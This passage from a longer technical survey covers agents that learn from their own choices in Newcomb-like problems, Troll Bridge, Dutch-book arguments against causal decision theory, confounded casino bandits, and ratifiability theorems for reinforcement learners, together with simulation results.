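the sum it takes + b × 100 × the predicted probability that it would take the 5 if b were 0.

When b is 0 there is no bonus, so the 10 is better. When b is 1 the bonus depends on what the agent would have done in the other case, so the 10 is still better. The agent therefore always takes the 10 and averages 10. If it took the 5 whenever b was 0, it would get 5 in half of the rounds and 110 in the other half, an average of 57.5. Exploring the 5 when b is 0 never reveals this benefit, which comes in rounds where b is 1. Garrabrant gives poker as an everyday example. At an early stage, before it knows b, the agent can recognize the benefit and commit to the better policy.

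Demski calls this solution "a dirty trick" because it depends on choosing the right stage, and he has no principle for choosing it. If the stage is too early, the market's beliefs are still close to nonsense. If it is too late, those beliefs already incorporate the prediction or the bit, and the old mistake recurs. A slower-growing early stage solves more problems in the long run, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies.

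An agent that relies on proofs may have no right stage at which to decide. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, it would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, yet late enough to have checked that the predictor proves nothing false, and it is very unlikely that it can do both. A logical inductor has a better chance because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger proof system.

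It is also disputed whether the proof-based agent does anything wrong. A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* says that one could defend taking both boxes, since the agent's formal system doesn't prove that the predictor's is consistent. The commenter worries instead that the agent proves that taking one box would earn $0 but not that it would earn $1 million. If the agent is certain not to take one box, both statements are vacuously true, and one would expect it to prove both or neither.

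### Scoring counterfactuals

Exploring at an early stage only postpones one of the difficulties. By the later stage, when the agent acts, it knows whether it will explore, so conditioning on the other action again means dividing by a probability close to zero. Stiennon built the framework in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* to isolate this problem.

The agent receives an observation, which may reveal whether it is about to explore, and a prior that correctly describes how it behaves. It then forecasts the reward for every action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest forecast, but occasionally picks one at random. Because the prior must describe an agent that uses that same prior, Stiennon needs a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable prior exists.

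He judges the agent by its reward and by the accuracy of its forecast for the action it takes, since no other forecast can be checked. An agent can do fairly well by ignoring the observation. In the earlier example, A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 0.8 in a tenth of situations and 0.3 in the rest, so that agent would always choose A and get 0.5. Using the observation would raise its average reward to 0.53, but an agent that updates on it in the ordinary way also learns that it isn't exploring, and then has no forecast for the action it doesn't take.

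Stiennon later defined an agent that solves the problem within this framework. It considers different ways of pairing each observation with the one it would have received had it been exploring, and uses the pairing with the highest reward expected in advance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the exploration rate is ε, its forecast for the action taken is within 4√ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − √ε. When ε is 0.01, the bound is nearly useless because it allows an error of 0.4, but when ε is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.04 with probability at least 99%.

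However, the reward in that framework depends only on the action and a hidden state, so the environment cannot respond to exploration differently than to choice. The agent gets good estimates partly because the framework assumes consistency.

Stiennon had earlier tried to combine the two stages of a market directly, using an idea from differential privacy, the study of how to release information without revealing particular facts. The combination would keep the early stage's uncertainty about whether the agent explores, and add all the information from the later stage that carried no information about the action. He withdrew this proposal after finding major flaws. The theorem and examples needed a different measure of information, and much of the work was deciding by hand which facts to include.

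One commenter on Stiennon's framework calls exploration a hack, because an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that uncertainty should be enough. Another asks why nearly all bandit algorithms explore if it is only a hack. The reply is that bandit algorithms explore to learn for later rounds, whereas exploration in a one-off decision only keeps the probability in the denominator above zero.

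### A troll that punishes exploration

In the Newcomb-like problems, exploration misleads because nobody expects it, whereas in Troll Bridge the environment reacts to exploration itself. An agent can stay put and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019), which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, counts random exploration as a bad reason.

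Suppose a simple learner explores in 2% of rounds, crosses in half of those, and initially expects crossing to go badly. In 10,000 rounds it crosses about 100 times, always to explore, and loses 10 each time. Its estimate of −10 for crossing has no sampling error, but it would gain 10 if it crossed because it thought crossing was a good idea.

A learner that starts out optimistic has no such trouble. It crosses on purpose in 98% of rounds, and its crossings earn 9.8 on average, so it keeps crossing. Demski therefore doesn't regard this trouble as the real Troll Bridge problem, in which agents that reason logically refuse to cross whatever they believed at the start.

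Suppose the learner also reasons about its own program and gives probability 1 to anything it has proved. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in this round, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I have proved C, and I cross anyway.
2. I know that staying pays 0, and I respect proofs, so I can't be crossing because it looks better.
3. I must be exploring, or else my logic is inconsistent and I am crossing for that reason.
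4. The troll blows up the bridge in either case, so I get −10, as C says.

The agent has proved that if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the failure in the proof-based five-and-ten problem, C is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and stops crossing except to explore.

The same thing happens without exploration. The agent might instead follow the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it is certain it won't take, and the troll might punish only crossings caused by that rule. If the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never applies and the bridge is safe. The agent can't prove its own consistency, and it becomes certain that the bridge would blow up, when it could have treated inconsistency as a small risk. It would refuse to cross even if it lost only a millionth of a point in an explosion and gained 10 points from a safe crossing.

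According to Demski, whose post leaves out the details of this case, a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 in nearly every round, and then find the proof and stop. It stops because of an argument about what crossing would mean, despite the strong evidence from its long record of deliberate crossings. Choosing policies at an early stage only delays this, because the early stage also keeps growing and eventually includes the proof.

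### Whether Troll Bridge is a fair test

*Musings on Exploration* argues that it isn't. People use randomised trials to find out what causes what, and the troll attacks exactly those trials. A similar troll can defeat most bandit algorithms. If an algorithm gives extra credit to informative actions, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that credit is large. The post at first exempts Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis. After a commenter objects that this is random too, the post's author agrees that a troll could punish any crossing that isn't the highest-ranked action. The post adds that a person could also fail if the troll blew up the bridge whenever that person felt like trying something unusual.

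Demski accepts much of this for learners that don't use logic. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he says that a fair version of the problem must defeat the agent whatever its initial beliefs, while leaving the impression that the agent could simply have crossed. A troll that punishes only exploration fails the first requirement, because an agent that starts out optimistic about crossing gets across. A troll that also punishes any crossing without a record of earlier successes fails the second. No agent could ever build up such a record, so every crossing would be punished and the agent would be right to stop trying.

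He thinks the logical version passes both tests, though several commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the agent. One restates its reasoning. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, and it could prove that only if its logic was inconsistent. In that case the bridge would blow up, so the agent had better not cross. Another commenter says that an observer who knew the program and saw the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But this commenter thinks the agent should ignore that inference when it decides, and consider only what crossing would cause.

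Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving his queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so he decides against the move. After a long exchange, Demski concedes that a player may reasonably take a bad-looking move as a sign that he will play badly. He still objects to circular cases, where the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after making it. He admits that the purely proof-based agent may be reasoning sanely, since it can never take a calculated risk. He sees no excuse for certainty in the agent with probabilities, because it can take such risks.

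Another commenter suggests that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof, or erase the proof from memory. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable.

### A bet against disagreeing estimates

The agents that fail the Troll Bridge problem judge crossing by its conditional expectation, the reward they expect given that they cross. One possible remedy is to use a separate counterfactual expectation, which needn't follow every proof about what crossing implies. But Demski has also argued that an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ can be made to lose money with certainty.

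Suppose a small box contains $1, and a large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the large box, and nothing otherwise. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it will take only the large box. Its expected payoff conditional on doing so is $10, because the predictor will have foreseen it. A causal reasoner treats the content of the large box as already settled, so it expects $10 × 0.01, or $0.10, from taking only that box.

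A bookmaker now offers a bet. If the agent takes only the large box, the bookmaker pays it whatever the box contains minus $0.10. Otherwise the bet is void.

- **Before the decision**, the agent values the bet by its ordinary probabilities, at 0.01 × $9.90, or about $0.10. It gladly pays $0.08.
- **During the decision**, it uses its causal estimates. If it takes the large box, it expects to find $0.10 there, so the bet is worth nothing. If it takes both boxes, the bet is void. It therefore sells the bet back for $0.04 whatever it does.

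The agent has lost $0.04 without learning anything in between. *Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski, 2019) notes that the loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent gave a 0.01% chance to taking only the large box, the bookmaker could get about a hundredth as much. The bet therefore gives the agent the least incentive to correct its estimates for the rarest actions, which also have the least data.

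One reply is that a forced exploration round needn't expose the agent in this way. If the 1% comes from a coin that may override its choice, the agent can intend to take both boxes and still expect the coin to make the bet pay off, so it has no reason to sell the bet cheaply. Demski answers that a decision theory should give good advice to agents that are unsure what they will do, whatever makes them unsure. He concedes that the argument doesn't apply if the agent knows its action, because a bet on an impossible event is worth nothing at any time.

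*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a related case that doesn't require the agent to change its valuation. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Because she can't have predicted that he would buy both, at least one box seems to him to have an even chance or better of containing $3, which would make it worth $1.50 or more. A causal decision theorist buys that box, but a box he buys contains the money at most 25% of the time, so he loses at least $0.25 on average. In a second scenario, he can pay beforehand to avoid the offer, and he does, so his loss is certain.

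### Estimates that agree without being the same

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries to satisfy both arguments. Demski wants the agent's counterfactual expectations to match its conditional ones in every situation it actually meets, without being calculated from them. On the bridge, the agent would have a counterfactual estimate of 10 for crossing. Even if it supposed it had proved C, it might still cross because of this estimate. That is a good reason to cross, so the troll would let it pass. The second step of the argument then fails, so the agent never proves C. Its conditional expectation for crossing can also stay at 10, which leaves no difference for a bookmaker to exploit.

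The difficulty is how an agent would learn such estimates. Demski considers two theories about the boxes with $1 and $10. Under the causal theory, the choice doesn't affect the large box, so taking both always pays $1 more. Under the other theory, taking only the large box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. If the agent is equally likely to take only the large box or both, the expected payoffs under the causal theory are $5 for the large box and $6 for both.

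The agent takes the large box and finds $10. Demski suspects that this doesn't count in favour of the second theory, although it should. The market prices the payoff of each choice separately, and trading on both continues after the choice. Traders who believe the causal theory now conclude that taking both would have paid $11. If they dominate the market, they set the price for taking both, and traders who bet on $1 lose their money although no observation has contradicted them.

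The market could cancel bets on the action the agent didn't take, so that the second theory would keep its winnings. Cancelled bets protected the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem, but here they would protect the true theory. However, proofs affect the usual conditional bets in a logical inductor, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski would need a kind of bet that the market cancels but that such proofs don't affect, and he hasn't constructed one.

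Eisenstat once defended the agent that keeps to the causal theory. This agent might believe that the predictor puts $10 in the large box only when the agent takes that box as an experiment. It would then find the $10 in every trial, but the trials would give it no evidence about taking the box for any other reason. Demski agrees that an agent can't learn to abandon this belief, but he doesn't want a learning method that favours it forever in an ordinary Newcomb problem. Eisenstat has since accepted the betting argument.

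In the comments, Kosoy questions logical induction's standard that no trader should be able to exploit an agent's beliefs, asking why this matters if nobody in the agent's environment can make such trades. Demski grants that this is a weakness, but defends arguments from exploitation in general because they have led to appealing principles. Another critic asks how the counterfactual estimates would work. The critic argues that an agent that could never revise its belief that crossing yields 10 would pass the test for no good reason, and that if it revised its estimates by something resembling logic, a troll might punish failures of that too. A later commenter reports having a theory that crosses the bridge and takes only the large box, but it doesn't explain how an agent would learn.

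In *coherent care*, Demski returns to actions that an agent never takes. He wants the probabilities in a decision problem to match what actually happens, so these actions have probability zero and their conditional value is undefined. One solution he likes is a trembling hand, where the agent takes every action with some small probability. It then uses the values that its estimates approach as this probability shrinks to zero. This gives every action a value, but it doesn't solve Garrabrant's problem. As long as the market can't predict the trembles, the 10 pays exactly 5 more than the 5 however rare the trembles become, so the limit also favours the 10.

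## Theorems and simulations of learners whose choices carry information

In most of the thought experiments above, exploration misled the agent because a predictor responded to its habits. A choice can also carry information about the payoff because a hidden factor influences both, as in the casino where gamblers are inclined to choose the wrong machine. Researchers have built and analysed learners for both cases, and the remedy for a hidden factor does not work against a predictor.

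### The casino's payouts

In Bareinboim and colleagues' casino, gamblers don't take into account whether they are drunk or whether the machine's lights are blinking. Each is true half of the time, independently of the other. Sober gamblers lean towards machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they are blinking, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. The machines have sensors and adjust the chance of winning. Bold figures mark the machine that the gambler leans towards.

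| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **0.10** | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.40 |

On either machine, these chances average out to 15% for gamblers who follow their inclination, 30% for those who choose by coin toss and 45% for those who go against their inclination. The law requires 30%, so an inspector who assigns gamblers to machines by coin toss finds no violation. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing by coin toss.

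In every column, the better machine is the one the gambler isn't inclined to play, so he does as well by playing against his inclination as he would by knowing both hidden facts.

The agent can learn this by treating its intention as part of the situation. Players who were about to choose machine 1 all played it, so observed play can't directly show what they would have won on machine 2. Randomising which machine is played, separately for each intention, provides the missing trials.

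In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling without the intention had an average regret of 150, the same as choosing by coin flip, which loses 0.15 per round. With the intention as context, the regret fell to 11. A third version, which started with the observed win rates and also favoured more strongly whichever machine was ahead, had a regret of about 1. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

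The ranking was the same with a second set of payouts, where machine 1 does better in observed play (0.40 against 0.15) and machine 2 does slightly better under randomisation (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to play against one's inclination. The regrets were 84, 13 and 5.

### Combining observed, randomised and intention-specific data

With two machines, the agent can work out the best policy without any trials of its own if it has enough data of the other two kinds. The randomised win rate of machine 2 is an average over gamblers who lean towards it and gamblers who don't. Half of them lean each way, so

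0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × v,

which gives v = 0.45 for those who lean towards machine 1.

With k machines, there are k² combinations of intention and action. Observed play gives the values of k of them, and the randomised win rates give k equations. That leaves k² − 2k values to learn by trial, which is none for two machines and eight for four.

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, study a casino with four machines. Gamblers win 20% of the time on the machine they lean towards and 40% on a random one. Whichever machine they lean towards, the other three pay out 30%, 50% and 60% of the time. Suppose the agent knows that machine 1 pays out 20% of the time for gamblers who lean towards it, and has learned that the rates for two of the other groups are 30% and 50%. The four groups are equally common and the machine's average rate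 across them is 40%, so the rate for the last group must be 60%.

Their learner combines such calculated values with the averages from its own trials, giving more weight to estimates with less variance. Over 3,000 rounds its regret was 42, compared with 65 for a learner that used observed play but no randomised data. With a different set of payouts, the regrets were 37 and 65. A learner that ignored its intentions would lose 0.20 per round in the first casino, or 600 in total.

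The method needs a large record of other players whose inclinations arise in the same way as the agent's. It also works poorly for rare intentions, because the calculation divides by how often the intention occurs. If an agent nearly always intends A and intends B in only 1% of rounds, an error of 0.005 in B's randomised average becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimate for the rounds where it intends B.

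The intention can also be someone else's. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues extend the method to sequences of decisions, with an example in which software manages a shop's stock and can overrule the manager. The immediate reward averages 0.9 when the software does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 when it does the same. The software can treat the stock level and the manager's intention together as the current state and plan with ordinary methods. If it replaced the manager completely, it would lose the information in those intentions.

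### Payoffs that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The experiment may well favour careful driving, since fewer accidents outweigh slightly longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that they are timid and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

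Rewards in their model can depend on the policy as well as on the action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only one box with probability p. On average, taking one box pays 10p and taking both pays 10p + 5. The policy's average reward is therefore 5 + 5p, which is highest when p is 1.

Recording the agent's initial intention doesn't help here. Taking both boxes pays 5 more whatever that intention is, because the payoff depends on p and not on a hidden cause of the intention. Separate averages for each intention would therefore all favour taking both.

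Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available while the agent follows that policy. Their main theorem assumes that the probability of choosing an action with a clearly lower estimate tends to zero, and that the estimates become accurate if the policy settles. Under these assumptions, the learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other, its estimates would eventually rank another action higher, and it would switch. Standard methods meet the second assumption if they explore every action infinitely often and the payoffs vary continuously with the policy.

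Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, so a learner of this kind that explores forever can't settle on taking one box, even though that would double its reward. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one box, because the theorem then only requires the actions it still takes to be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets that condition.

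The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the first of two actions pays

1 − 100(p − 0.5)²,

where p is the probability of taking it, and the second always pays 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and earns −24.

Bell and colleagues still think such learners are useful, because most real environments respond mainly to actions. Some of these learners also find the best policy in policy-dependent problems, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's probability of playing each move.

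### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The payoff is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which has an average payoff of 5.

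A learner that explores 1% of the time always strongly favours one city, so it can't choose between the two with equal probability. While it favours Damascus, the average reward is 0.1 for staying there and 9.9 for fleeing to Aleppo. Once it learns this, it switches to favouring Aleppo, and the two values swap. Its average reward is only about 0.2 per round, whichever city it favours.

A softmax learner can mix its actions because it takes each one with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a temperature that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also ratifiable, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy within 5,000 rounds if the temperature fell slowly enough.

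Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy chooses uniformly, but a softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

They suspect the same of a rock-paper-scissors game in which the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In simulations, a softmax learner's policy kept changing. A learner with a fixed exploration rate of 1% cycled through the actions in longer and longer phases, so even its long-run action frequencies did not seem to settle. It still earns about −0.09 per round, because it plays the same action nearly all the time within each phase. The best possible result is 0, which an agent gets by always playing the same action and so always drawing. The uniform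 policy, the only ratifiable one, earns −3.

### Valuing whole policies

These failures arise because the learner assigns values to actions while the environment responds to policies. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies. Such learners usually settle on the best policy they consider.

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also compares policies. In simulation, it faced a Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the large one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, raising the probability of taking only the large box by p adds 10(2α − 1)p dollars to that box's expected contents and gives up p dollars from the small box. Taking one box is therefore best when α exceeds 0.55, and the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. However, the agent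 knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its planning and not its ability to learn.

### Which hypotheses an agent must test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of learning that never defines what an untaken option would have paid. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

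- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

The agent can therefore ignore a hypothesis that predicts no more reward than the agent already expects. It has to test infinitely often any hypothesis that keeps predicting more, but the theory sets no minimum rate of testing.

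This solves the ordinary five-and-ten problem, in which a wealthy trader kept the agent from ever taking the 10. The prediction of the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be at least 1. By the first condition, the agent must then also earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the 10.

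The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees its choice in every round, including the tests. When the agent tests a hypothesis that predicts $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, it gets only $1,000. If the predictor knew the agent's habits but couldn't foresee the tests, an agent that usually took one box would get $1,001,000 whenever it tested taking both. The same difficulty arises in Garrabrant's problem with the bonus.

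Comparing each reward with a promise also guards against biased tests. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. If it tests the rule "pick the largest" mainly on lists of small numbers, the rule's average reward will be misleadingly low. But if the rule promises the largest number on each list, the reward matches the promise every time. Random testing would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want their theory to depend on the agent having a source of randomness that its environment can't predict.

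They show that an agent can meet the conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. In round n, hypothesis i also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n i²), so that a hypothesis that has lost all its money can eventually afford another test.

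That can take a very long time. Suppose a reliable hypothesis always bids 0.6, while a bad one promises 1 for an option with a reward of 0.1. The bad one wins whenever its balance exceeds 0.6, and then loses about 0.5. The agent tests it fewer than 30 times in a million rounds if it is first on the list, but doesn't test it until around round 10²⁶ if it is tenth. A good hypothesis in tenth place could go untested for just as long. A larger allowance of 1/(√n i²) also meets the requirements and moves the tenth hypothesis's first test up to about round 950, but the agent then tests bad hypotheses more often.

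Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a general standard for such problems. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the learner chooses it, and the second pays p/4 more. Always choosing the first earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. Always choosing the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

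Their conditions allow many outcomes when two such agents play against each other. The agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also end up arbitrarily close to any other outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

### A trial that the predictor prevents

A perfect predictor can stop an agent from ever carrying out a test. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts he will pay her when they arrive. Suppose this happens every day and being left behind is very unpleasant but not fatal. The man usually pays, but wants to find out what happens if he doesn't, so he decides to refuse the next time he is in town. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. His decision still stands the next day, so she leaves him there again, and he never gets to town to carry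 it out.

If he experiments on particular days he chooses, instead of waiting for his next visit to town, he can avoid getting stuck and loses only the rides on those days. But he still never refuses to pay in town, because he doesn't get there on any day when he would refuse. Overlap therefore fails for that action, and more exploration can't restore it.

His log does record what happens on days when he plans to refuse. By comparing those days with the others, he can learn from a few trials that planning to refuse leaves him in the desert. He doesn't need to estimate what would happen if he refused in town. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence can also infer that someone is predicting it. AIXI can't infer this directly, because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.

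The hitchhiker has to record the plan he will actually follow, whereas the gambler records an inclination that he may then override. A hitchhiker who first intended to pay and then didn't would gain nothing, because a perfect predictor would also foresee the change of mind. The gambler's method works only because the payouts depend on drunkenness and blinking lights, not on the rule he follows. If the casino noticed that gamblers had begun to play against their inclinations, it could swap the payouts, and they would be back to winning 15% of the time.
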